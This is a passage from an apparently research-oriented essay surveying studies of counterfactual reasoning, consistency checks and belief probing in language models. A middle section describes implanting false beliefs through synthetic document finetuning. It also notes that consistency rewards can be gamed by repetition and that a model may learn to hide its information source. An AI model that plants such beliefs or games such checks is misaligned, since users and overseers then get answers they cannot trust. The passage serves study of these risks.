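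After UniCo training, the models' written reasoning also agreed better with their answers on medical, legal and table-reading questions. To test this, experimenters altered a model's reasoning partway through and checked whether the rest of the reasoning and the answer stayed consistent with the alteration. On medical questions, Qwen3-4B's pass rate rose from 31.2% to 94.6%. Such consistency would help someone reading a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer. But the result supports the threshold claim less directly than it may seem to, because a model can also pass by going along with a mistake the experimenters inserted, and the test doesn't show whether the model reports what it believes.

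### Whether the skill appears at a particular point

CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals are well suited to detecting a sudden improvement, because the random forest failed on them and Clarke and colleagues tested many generations of OpenAI models on the same 960 questions.

| Model | Without reasoning | With medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | not tested |
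| GPT-4o | 61.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 93.4% |

Without reasoning, the models improved slowly and unevenly after GPT-4. Letting a model reason before it answered raised scores much more, by over 20 points for each of the three models tested both ways. DeepSeek-V3 made a similar gain on CounterBench when it followed a set procedure. On open-ended questions, scores rose gradually from small models to large ones. On UniCo, they depended heavily on the type of question and its form.

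So models don't acquire the skill at a single point. A developer could still choose a pass mark, such as 90% on deterministic counterfactuals. GPT-5.5 would pass it with reasoning and fail it without, although its weights store the same facts in both cases. Reasoning might well make those facts easier to elicit too, but only a separate test of elicitation could show that.

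## Where counterfactual answers become inconsistent, and why

Benchmarks score each answer separately, so their scores don't show whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a user might tell a model that X and Y were both 1 in the machine where Y = X xor U. The model might correctly say that U was 0, but then say that Y would still have been 1 if X had been 0. These answers contradict each other, because the machine outputs 0 when X and U are both 0. Counterfactual consistency is agreement among a model's answers to factual and counterfactual questions that are logically or causally linked, as these two are.

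Consistency checks are an appealing way to probe latent knowledge because they don't require knowing the correct answers. The vault's owner can notice that two of the AI's answers about the diamond conflict even if she can't see whether it is on its pedestal. She then knows there is a mistake, but not which answer to reject or where in the reasoning it occurred.

### The stages of a counterfactual answer

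Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided the reasoning into four stages and tested each one separately. Their running example is a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. To say what she would have scored with tutoring, a model has to do the following:

1. Identify the variables. Tutoring is the exposure, the thing that might have been different, and the exam score is the outcome. Study time is a mediator, because tutoring affects the score partly by changing how long she studies. Family income is a covariate, a background condition that may influence the rest.
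2. Draw the causal graph that connects these variables.
3. Identify the change, from no tutoring to tutoring.
4. Work out the consequences, first for the mediator and then for the outcome. In the example, tutoring raises her study time to nine hours and her score to 85.

If x′ is the new exposure and z the covariate, the last stage amounts to

Y′ = f_Y(x′, f_M(x′, z), z),

where f_M gives the mediator and f_Y the outcome.

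The student's actual score of 78 doesn't appear in this formula. Any student from a low-income family would get the same prediction of 85, so a model doesn't have to infer from the 78 whether this student is unusually able. The stages cover the second and third steps of Pearl's procedure, changing the cause and recomputing the outcome, but mostly leave out the first step, inferring the hidden background.

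Yang and colleagues applied the scheme to seven models on 11 datasets of text, images, arithmetic and code. At each stage they supplied the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that one mistake could not cause the next. The models usually found the change, and their causal graphs mostly scored above 90 out of 100. But the graphs were easy to draw, because the arrows follow the same pattern in every case once the variables are labeled.

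The models lost more accuracy on the variables themselves. The table gives results for a strong and a weak model on CRASS, which asks about everyday scenes such as opening a treasure chest, and on a dataset of programming tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model omits a correct item or adds a wrong one.

| What the model has to find | GPT-5, everyday scenes | GPT-5, code | Llama 4 Scout, everyday scenes | Llama 4 Scout, code |
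|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 92.3 | 71.7 | 88.5 | 66.5 |
| Mediator as it happened | 87.4 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 64.7 |
| Outcome as it happened | 91.7 | 70.6 | 87.4 | 69.0 |
| Mediator after the change | 92.1 | 75.3 | 70.1 | 45.8 |
| Outcome after the change | 88.0 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 39.2 |

Llama 4 Scout scores 24 to 30 points lower on the counterfactual outcome than on the actual outcome, even when given the correct graph. GPT-5 scores less than 4 points lower. It mostly struggles to read the code, which has little to do with counterfactuals.

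Some of the errors on mediators may be disagreements about labels. For a sentence about a marathon runner who collapses, Yang and colleagues expected the mediator to be dehydration and counted "overexertion" as a mistake. For a question about adding two plates to a table, the official mediator is the operation of addition, which few people would call a link in a causal chain.

The attempted remedies also suggest that the last stage matters most. Yang and colleagues gave four models tools, such as an object detector for images, to pick out the variables stated in the input. These tools raised the final score by 1 to 4 points, while prompts that made the models reason step by step about the unstated variables raised it by 3 to 11. More elaborate prompts sometimes did worse than simple ones, and the "overexertion" answer came from an elaborate prompt that had the model explore several lines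 of reasoning at once.

### Stored facts against the premise

A model can understand a counterfactual premise and still answer wrongly because the premise contradicts something it has learned. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) illustrates this with the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside its parametric knowledge that Paris is in France but keep its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. If it accepts the premise and agrees that the tower is in Paris but still answers "France", those three claims can't all be true.

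In their main experiment, the researchers prompted a model with a premise that one event causes another, followed by a yes/no question about causes. The premise could repeat what the model knew, add to it, contradict it or be irrelevant to the question. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 160 counterfactual examples with worked explanations. Guessing would score 50%.

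| Premise | Question | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive rain causes flooding (already known) | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90% or more | 90% or more |
| Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables (new) | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% | about 90% |
| Excessive rain makes deserts expand (contradicts knowledge) | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% | slightly higher |
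| Fatty food causes heart attacks (irrelevant) | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 | higher than before |

Fine-tuning helped a lot when the premise was merely new and hardly at all when it contradicted what the model knew. It also lowered the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions with an irrelevant premise.

The result for contradictory premises is partly a matter of interpretation. The prompt asks whether one event "logically" causes another and invites the model to extrapolate beyond the context. If told that heavy rain makes deserts expand, one person might conclude that it helps cacti, which grow in deserts, while another might object that heavy rain still drowns them, since the premise doesn't rule that out. A score near 50% could reflect this ambiguity as well as a failure to set knowledge aside. Similarly, the wording of CounterBench's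 questions may explain some of its chance-level scores.

Yamin and colleagues avoided the ambiguity in a second experiment, with small transformers that they trained from scratch on an invented network of facts. The models first learned to combine two facts to answer questions they had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned them on counterfactual questions of three types, in equal numbers. Translated into ordinary facts, the types are:

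- **The premise changes the first fact needed.** If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
- **The premise changes the second fact needed.** If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?
- **The premise is irrelevant.** If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the name in the premise, which is right for the second question ("Italy") but wrong for the others ("Spain" and "Canada"). With more training they got better at the first type and worse at the second, and they never became good at ignoring an irrelevant premise. The loss of older knowledge during further training does not fully explain this, because a model fine-tuned instead to write out the intermediate facts, without any false premise, reached 100%.

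Mixing counterfactual questions into the original training worked much better. Accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three types, and did so sooner when a special marker preceded each counterfactual question. So a transformer can learn when to set a fact aside, but brief fine-tuning may be a poor way to teach this.

The small models relied too much on the premise, whereas the commercial ones tended to rely on stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suspect that the later training of commercial models, which rewards factual accuracy, makes them less likely to reason from a false statement. If so, some counterfactual errors are side effects of training a model to state facts accurately. The model that answers "France" can retrieve the fact about Paris but does so when it should not.

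### Answers that drift towards intuition

An answer can also be wrong without any false premise, if common sense conflicts with the evidence. In a well-known study, Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 findings from economics and social science, classed as counter-intuitive (21), obvious (13) or ambiguous (6). Each model received five differently worded prompts per finding, ten times each, for a total of 8,000 trials.

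For 26 of the findings, the question was whether the outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. The other 14 had yes/no questions, which the models nearly always got right. On the eight counter-intuitive findings with the harder three-way question, average accuracy was 69%.

He then used majority voting, taking the most common of the ten repeated answers. This raised accuracy on those eight findings to only 71.9%. If each answer had an independent 69% chance of being right, a majority of ten would be right at least 83% of the time. A model that gets one of these questions wrong must therefore tend to give the same wrong answer again.

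Stable errors don't necessarily come from intuition, though. The models scored about the same, 68.2%, on the obvious findings, where common sense agrees with the research. The errors could also come from the wording of the question. The fines increased lateness, so the correct answer to what would have happened without them is "decrease". A model will answer "increase" if it has the study's finding right but fails to reverse the direction, or if it has the finding backwards but reverses it correctly. If it makes both mistakes, it will give the correct answer, "decrease".

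Comparing the prompts helps to separate these explanations. The figures in the last column follow from He's overall averages.

| Prompt | Counter-intuitive findings | Other findings in the same format |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | about 73% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 64.7% | about 48% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 83.8% | about 97% |
| Structured list of mechanisms and confounders | 85% | about 98% |
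| Mentions analysts who think the policy did nothing | 41.6% | about 31% |

Step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated errors on the other findings, which suggests that many of those errors were slips in reversing the direction. About one answer in six was still wrong on the counter-intuitive findings, and the gap between the two groups is the study's best evidence that models lean towards intuitive answers. The table also shows why majority voting helped so little, since the 69% is an average over all five prompts, and a prompt that suggests a wrong answer will probably mislead a model the same way on every repetition.

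He describes the remaining errors as a failure to reason with knowledge the models have. His evidence is that models did no better on heavily cited studies. But all 40 findings are fairly prominent, so citation counts may be a poor guide to which ones a model has learned. The four models also differed widely. On the counter-intuitive findings in the harder format, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% and GPT-4.1 only 43.2%. The study has only eight such findings, and three human judges reached only fair agreement about which results are intuitive, so it is better evidence that the pull toward intuitive answers exists than of how strong it is.

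### Answers to the parts and to the whole

A causal chain is a stricter test because the correct answers about its links determine the correct answer about the whole chain. In *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) use a rung-three quantity called the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a cause X and an effect Y, PNS is the chance that Y would happen with X and would not happen without X.

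Suppose X can affect Y only through C. Then X makes the difference to Y only if X makes the difference to C and C makes the difference to Y. If the background influences on the links are independent, and switching a cause on never switches its effect off, the chances multiply:

PNS(X, Y) = PNS(X, C) × PNS(C, Y).

If the two links in a chain have PNS values of 0.8 and 0.5, the whole chain has a PNS of 0.4, their product. A model whose answers imply 0.8 and 0.5 for the links but 0.1 for the chain is right about both links, but its answers are inconsistent. If its answers instead imply 1.0 and 0.5 for the links and 0.5 for the chain, they are consistent but wrong about the first link and the chain. Maasch and colleagues recommend measuring both internal consistency, which is agreement between equivalent quantities, and external validity, which is agreement with the truth.

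In their test problem, a host hands out candies to eight guests at a party. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven. Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if he gets at least seven himself, and similar rules connect the other guests. Xinyu's mood can affect Yasmin's only through Celine's and then Daphne's. The researchers asked yes/no questions, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies, and calculated each PNS from many answers instead of asking for a probability. They counted an estimate as valid if it was within 10% of the true value.

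Without worked examples, GPT-4o gave valid estimates at most 3% of the time for any quantity. After two worked examples, it gave valid estimates for individual parts of the chain more than 77% of the time on average, and the products of these estimates were valid more than 95% of the time. Yet when the researchers asked directly about Xinyu's effect on Yasmin, none of GPT-4o's estimates were valid. Of the seven models, only OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was right about both the parts and the whole.

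In some of its written reasoning, GPT-4o followed only the first part of the chain. It also missed some of a guest's causes, or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from the rule it had just stated. Its average error was more than ten times as large with six intermediate guests as with three. This fits the difficulty that Yang and colleagues found in the last stage, where a change must pass through a mediator to reach the outcome.

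The researchers did the multiplication, not GPT-4o. Its answers about the links were enough to work out the answer for the whole chain, although it could not answer that question directly. Someone who wanted that answer could have asked about each link and combined the results herself. This is a single puzzle, tested on models that newer ones have overtaken, so it demonstrates a way to find inconsistencies but is little evidence of how common they are now.

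### Caution that depends on the context

Some inconsistencies arise before any causal calculation, when a model doesn't raise a causal question that it would raise elsewhere. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied whether models point out that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. In one of his six scenarios, firms that adopted AI agents hold fewer meetings. The agents may have made meetings unnecessary, or the firms may have already decided to cut meetings and adopted the agents for that reason.

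Okumura gave the model each scenario with two prompts, an academic one in which he asked it to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships, and an advisory one in which he asked for a recommendation to present at a management meeting. Another model scored the responses. To count as cautious, a response had to name a specific problem, such as reverse causation or a missing control group. In a second experiment, he followed the advisory response with a one-sentence request to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships.

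| Model | Cautious responses, academic prompt | Cautious responses, advisory prompt | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the cautious advisory responses came from one scenario, whose prompt asked how the firm should judge the matter. In that scenario, 34 of 40 responses were cautious, compared with only 1 of 200 responses in the other five, which asked for things like an effective way to explain the benefits.

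Okumura concludes that the models have the caution but suppress it when they try to be helpful. Their recovery after a single sentence rules out a simple lack of ability. But the academic prompt and the request to reconsider both ask for a causal assessment, and the advisory prompt does not, so part of the difference may just be that the models answer the question they get. A model is inconsistent only if it tells managers that the agents will reduce meetings and tells a researcher that the data can't show this, not if it merely leaves out the caveat for managers.

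The evidence has other limits. All the prompts were in Japanese, and all six scenarios concern the adoption of AI in organisations. The scoring model was Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four under test. Okumura checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 90%, but all 50 were scores it had given its own advisory responses.

Even so, an effect this large is a reason for caution when using test scores to predict what a model will volunteer. An evaluator who used only the academic prompt would conclude that these models almost always notice weak causal evidence, but a manager who asked for a slide would almost never hear about it. The recovery is encouraging for elicitation because the manager needs to add only one question, though she has to know that it is worth asking.

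### Double counterfactual consistency

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a consistency check that a model can run on itself. It relies on the fact that making a change and then undoing it should restore the original answer. They call it double counterfactual consistency, and it works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It invents a change to the question and answers the changed version.
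3. It invents a second change that reverses the first, and answers again.
4. A program compares the first and third answers. The model passes if they match.

In one of their examples, a shop sells 40 TVs. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. The model Phi-4 calculates 40 − (10 + 5) = 25 OLED TVs. It then adds a promotion that sells five more smart TVs while the total stays at 40, and gets 40 − (15 + 5) = 20. When it removes the promotion, it gets 25 again, so it passes.

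Phi-4 fails on another problem, which asks how many bouncy balls a woman bought if she now has 62 toys. It correctly answers 14, then supposes that she has 70 toys and answers 22. To reverse this change, it only needs to restore the total to 62. It does so, but also adds that she miscounted her stuffed animals, and gets 16. Its arithmetic is right at every step, but the check fails because the third question differs from the original. A failed check therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first answer is wrong.

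Lin and colleagues use the check in three ways. The first is as a measurement, where they report the share of questions on which a model passes. How this share compared with accuracy depended on the task. On a set of school mathematics problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent, and on short programming puzzles the reverse was generally true.

The check can also filter answers when a model responds to questions. The model goes through all the steps and, if the first and third answers differ, starts again until they agree. This took about four attempts on average.

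The remaining use is in training, where the model gets a reward whenever the two answers match. This requires no answer key, so the model can even train on the questions it is about to answer. But it writes all three answers in one continuous text and can see the first when it gives the third, so it may just learn to repeat itself. Lin and colleagues stopped training early to limit this. They also suggest running each step separately and passing on only the previous answer, which would take more computation.

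Lin and colleagues tested the filter and the training on six open-weight models, the largest of them Phi-4. Both methods substantially improved most models' accuracy on school mathematics problems with an extra condition or a distracting detail, and training helped slightly more than filtering. The Qwen models did worse than usual on the problems with distracting details, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their normal way of reasoning, and removing the examples improved their results. Only the Llama models improved on programming puzzles with a counterfactual change. Accuracy on the original mathematics problems rose little or not at all, which Lin and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

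It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the counterfactual part of the procedure. Lin and colleagues compared the procedure with asking once and with adding worked examples to the prompt, but not with a simpler filter that asks the original question twice and keeps an answer only if it recurs. Any such filter removes errors that change between attempts. Neither method would help much with errors like those in He's study, where the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

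A model can also pass the check without getting the counterfactual right, because the check doesn't test the second answer. Phi-4 could have said that the promotion left 22 OLED sets and still passed, since it calculated its third answer from the original numbers without using the second.

A model can also pass with the wrong answer to the original question. In one problem, Sherry is 25, Sydney is twice as old as Sherry, and Randolph is five years older than Sydney. Randolph reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise his age is treated as 0. He is five years older, so the answer is 0. A small Llama model, which the researchers had deliberately trained for too long, stated that 55 is at least 63 and answered 55. It said that the answer to its changed question could not be determined, then restated the change instead of reversing it and answered 55 again.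 The model passes because its first and third answers match.

That model passed because it repeated an error. An evaluation simulator could instead pass by reasoning well, because a misinformed evaluator's conclusions can be fully consistent.

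## What inconsistent answers say about a model's beliefs

A model that contradicts itself about what would have happened may have no belief on the matter, a definite but false belief about what causes what, or different beliefs in different contexts. It may also have a true belief that it fails to apply or report. Better methods for eliciting latent knowledge can recover the truth only if the model has a true belief in at least some contexts, because a model with no belief has nothing to elicit and one with a false belief will give a false answer even if it is perfectly honest.

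### What would count as a belief

On the dispositional view, someone believes a thing if they tend to act, speak and reason as if it were true. A vault owner who believes her diamond is safe says so when asked, sleeps soundly, and would be surprised to find the pedestal empty. We can attribute the belief to her without examining her brain. She can also half-believe it, for instance if she says the diamond is safe but keeps getting up to check.

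Decision theorists have made this view more precise by inferring beliefs from bets, as the observer did with the AI that guards the diamond. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) doubts that this works for language models, because they can't collect their winnings and may have no desire for them. The paper also argues that models do too little besides produce text for their behaviour to reveal much. This second objection is weaker now that researchers test models on tasks with tools and code, but the objection about winnings remains.

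The alternative is to look for beliefs in a model's activations. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual approach as picking a candidate internal state and checking how far it does what a belief would do. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for this check, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A state is accurate if a probe that reads it is mostly right about things the model should know. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But on any set of settled facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell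 from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned something that matched truth only in affirmative sentences.

A model's degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and don't change when someone rewords a sentence. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's probabilities for even and odd still add up to 1. Coherence is too weak to identify a model's beliefs by itself, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

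Uniformity requires the same probe to work on different subjects, such as cities and plants. Otherwise a probe trained on questions with known answers would reveal little about questions whose answers nobody can check. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity, since models seem to encode truth differently for affirmative and negated statements about cities.

Use means that the state influences the model's behavior as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, and an experimenter then shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

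Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. In large models, they found strong accuracy, and shifting activations along a probe's direction reliably changed behaviour. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, as one would expect of models that contradict themselves, but the other results make it hard to argue that these models have no beliefs.

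None of the four standards requires a model to answer a counterfactual question. Researchers can test accuracy, coherence and uniformity using statements about the actual world. In tests of use, the experimenter supplies the counterfactual by changing the model's activations. A model could therefore meet all four standards and still be bad at counterfactual reasoning.

### Tracking the facts

Knowledge, unlike belief, may involve counterfactuals by definition. On Nozick's full account, someone knows a fact if four conditions hold, the third of which is the test that Demski criticised:

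1. The fact is true.
2. She believes it.
3. If it were false, she would not believe it.
4. If it were still true in slightly different circumstances, she would still believe it.

Her belief tracks the fact. The vault's owner fails this test even when the diamond is safe. If a thief had left a convincing fake, the camera would have shown the same picture and she would still have believed the diamond was safe.

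Tracking a fact is different from being able to reason about how one's beliefs would vary with it. The pedestal's weight sensor tracks the diamond well, because its reading would fall if the diamond were removed, but it can't reason about what it would have shown if things had been different. The owner's belief doesn't track the diamond, but she can correctly reason that she would still think the diamond was safe if a thief had left a good fake.

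A language model's beliefs can track the facts even if it reasons poorly about counterfactuals, and a model that reasons well about them can have beliefs that don't. Suppose a small model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris but can't answer any counterfactual questions. If the tower had been in Rome, the training text would have placed it there, and the model would have learned that instead. A more capable model may understand that if a mayor had resigned after its training ended, it would still name her as mayor. It would be reasoning correctly about a belief that no longer tracks the facts. The threshold claim is about this kind of reasoning, but someone who wants to learn whether the diamond is safe mainly needs a model whose beliefs track whether it is.

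### Two kinds of supposition

A wrong counterfactual answer doesn't show that a model's beliefs about the actual world conflict, because there are two ways to suppose something. Philosophers call one indicative, as in "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," and the other counterfactual, as in "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have."

The laws of probability constrain indicative supposition tightly. For any two claims A and B,

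P(B) = P(B | A) P(A) + P(B | not A) (1 − P(A)).

The probability of B is a weighted average of its probability given A and its probability given not-A, so it must lie between them. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.7, B given A 0.9, and B given not-A 0.8. These answers are incoherent whatever probability the model gives A, because 0.7 is not between 0.8 and 0.9. If the model had given B 0.84 instead, it would have to give A 0.4 to be coherent, so asking it about A would be a further check.

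The same law applies to the Kennedy case. Someone might be 99% sure that somebody killed Kennedy and 95% sure that Oswald did. That leaves a 5% chance that Oswald didn't, which includes the 1% chance that nobody did. So she must be 80% sure that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did. These figures don't determine how sure she should be that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. That depends on her other beliefs, such as whether a second gunman was waiting.

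Counterfactual probabilities don't have to average out in this way. Suppose 70% of patients recovered from a disease, 90% would have recovered if everyone had taken a certain drug, and 80% would have recovered if nobody had. The same three numbers are now coherent, as the following case shows.

| Patients | Share | Took the drug? | Recovered? | Would recover with the drug? | Would recover without it? |
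|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to the drug | 10% | yes | no | no | yes |
| Need the drug | 20% | no | no | yes | no |
| Recover either way | 70% | some did | yes | yes | yes |
| Total recovering | | | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The doctors gave the drug to the patients it harmed and withheld it from those who needed it, so fewer people recovered than if everyone or no one had taken it. Had they made the opposite choices, everyone would have recovered. Given the recovery rates if everyone or no one had taken the drug, the actual rate could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

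A tester looking for contradictions in a model's beliefs about the actual world therefore has to word questions carefully. Questions worded with "given that the patients took the drug" and "had the patients taken the drug" are about different quantities. If she asks about one and applies the rule for the other, she may mistake a coherent model for an incoherent one.

A model's counterfactual answers can still conflict with other things it accepts. In the xor machine example, the answer conflicts with the machine's rule, but the model's beliefs about the actual events remain consistent.

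### Beliefs that researchers implant

Researchers can study how a false belief affects a model's behavior by implanting one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning. Another model writes 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true, and the researchers train Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the fact in a persuasive prompt and with directly editing the weights that seem to store the relevant knowledge.

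Some of the false facts were plausible news, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of how well the training implanted each fact.

Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if the model applies it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. One false fact they tested was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model applied it, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that heat. Models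 trained on documents or given a prompt tended to use the false facts in such tasks, though less so when the facts were absurd. Models whose weights had been edited rarely used them.

The researchers challenged models that had been given a false fact by the two more successful methods. In one test, they told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. Models that had only read the fact in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

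When a model really holds a false belief, its answers to many different questions are wrong in the same direction, though the reasoning behind them can be correct. Suppose someone asked the cake model how hot an oven would have been if a baker had set it 100 degrees below the usual temperature for cakes. If the model answered "350°F", it would be wrong even though its counterfactual reasoning was correct.

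Other implanted beliefs depended on the context. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On the dispositional view, this model half-believed the law. Picking one of the two answers as what the model really thought would be misleading.

Slocum and colleagues also considered whether the models were only pretending to believe the false facts. They told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It gave the false answer to simple questions, but did badly at keeping up the pretence when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Separately, they trained a model on conversations with prompts in which they called the facts false and told it to play along. Once they removed those prompts, the model no longer accepted the facts. At least in these models, pretending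 a fact was true had different effects from believing it.

The experiments also suggest that such beliefs are only loosely related to the truth, because they vary with what the training text asserts and hardly at all with the reasons to trust it. In one version, every training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The model could recognise these documents as false when asked, but the warnings weakened only the most absurd beliefs. It also made no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions or invented ones.

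The internal evidence is harder to interpret because ordinary truth probes classed most of the false facts as true, whether the model had learned them from documents or only been given them in a prompt. So a probe can class a claim as true even though the model would abandon it under pressure.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts that the model already knew, and trained probes on 59 of these 60 subjects to tell true from false on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe's success doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted fact, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and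 the probe may have picked up on that.

### Belief in whatever the prompt states

Document training requires a separate run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact that appears in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in the marked part, and tested it on facts that were not in the training data. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it had read it. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

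When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, this model gave it up more readily than models trained on documents about that fact. It also had trouble with events after its training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt, though Slocum and colleagues found such events among the easiest to implant. The difference suggests that how deep a belief appears depends partly on whether the model can tell where it got the information.

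Sutradhar and Roger don't treat this behaviour as proof of belief. In a further stage of training, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt, which might have taught it only to stop mentioning its source. So they also used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared often when the original model processed a false fact in the prompt, but in the trained model they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. This is evidence that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting what it said, though a model could represent a fact as false in a way that doesn't appear as any of these words.

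### Falsehood and impossibility inside a model

A model's activations sometimes distinguish between kinds of statements more clearly than its answers do. An exploratory experiment from August 2026 compared activations and answers in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. For each of 15 topics, it gave the model a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a nonsensical sentence and an impossibility. Telling ordinary falsehoods from impossibilities matters for counterfactuals because, of the two, only ordinary falsehoods could have been true.

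In its answers, the model called 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods contradictions, but a probe on its activations separated ordinary falsehoods from impossibilities much better. The probe, which was trained to detect impossibility, reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 on topics outside its training data. AUC here is the chance that the probe gives a random impossibility a higher score than a random ordinary falsehood.

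A probe for truth, by contrast, had an AUC of 0.93 for separating impossible statements from true ones, but 0.20 for separating them from ordinary falsehoods. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.20 means the probe usually ranked the pair in reverse, apparently scoring the impossible statement as less false than the ordinary falsehood. So this model doesn't seem to represent impossibility as an extreme degree of falsehood.

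The result fits the idea that the model made a sound distinction internally but reported it badly. However, the model may just have used the word "contradiction" loosely, and 15 topics in one small model are not much evidence. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) describes a similar study, in which researchers compared the internal states of several models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, on pairs of commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences. They concluded that the models understand the world on a basic level.

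*Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a clearer case of a model having information but not using it well. Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer, but that representation is separate from its tendency to decline to answer, so the model can still answer a question it represents as unanswerable.

Activations can also show whether a belief changes when it should. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang et al., 2026) studies agents that rely on stored examples of past work. If those examples all treat "X" as mathematical notation, a question about social media should move the agent's internal state towards the social network X. If the state barely moves, the researchers call the memory false. They measured this movement before the agent answered. Their method distinguished false memories from faithful ones with an AUC between 0.76 and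 0.97, depending on the kind of error, while monitoring only the answers often failed.

Tran and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning, but the experimenters supply the alternative scenario. The agent only answers a new question and never has to work out what it would have believed. So the method tests whether a belief varies with the circumstances, as Nozick's account requires, not whether the agent can reason about that variation. The tester also has to decide in advance whether the belief should change, which is difficult if she doesn't know the truth.

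### Moore's paradox

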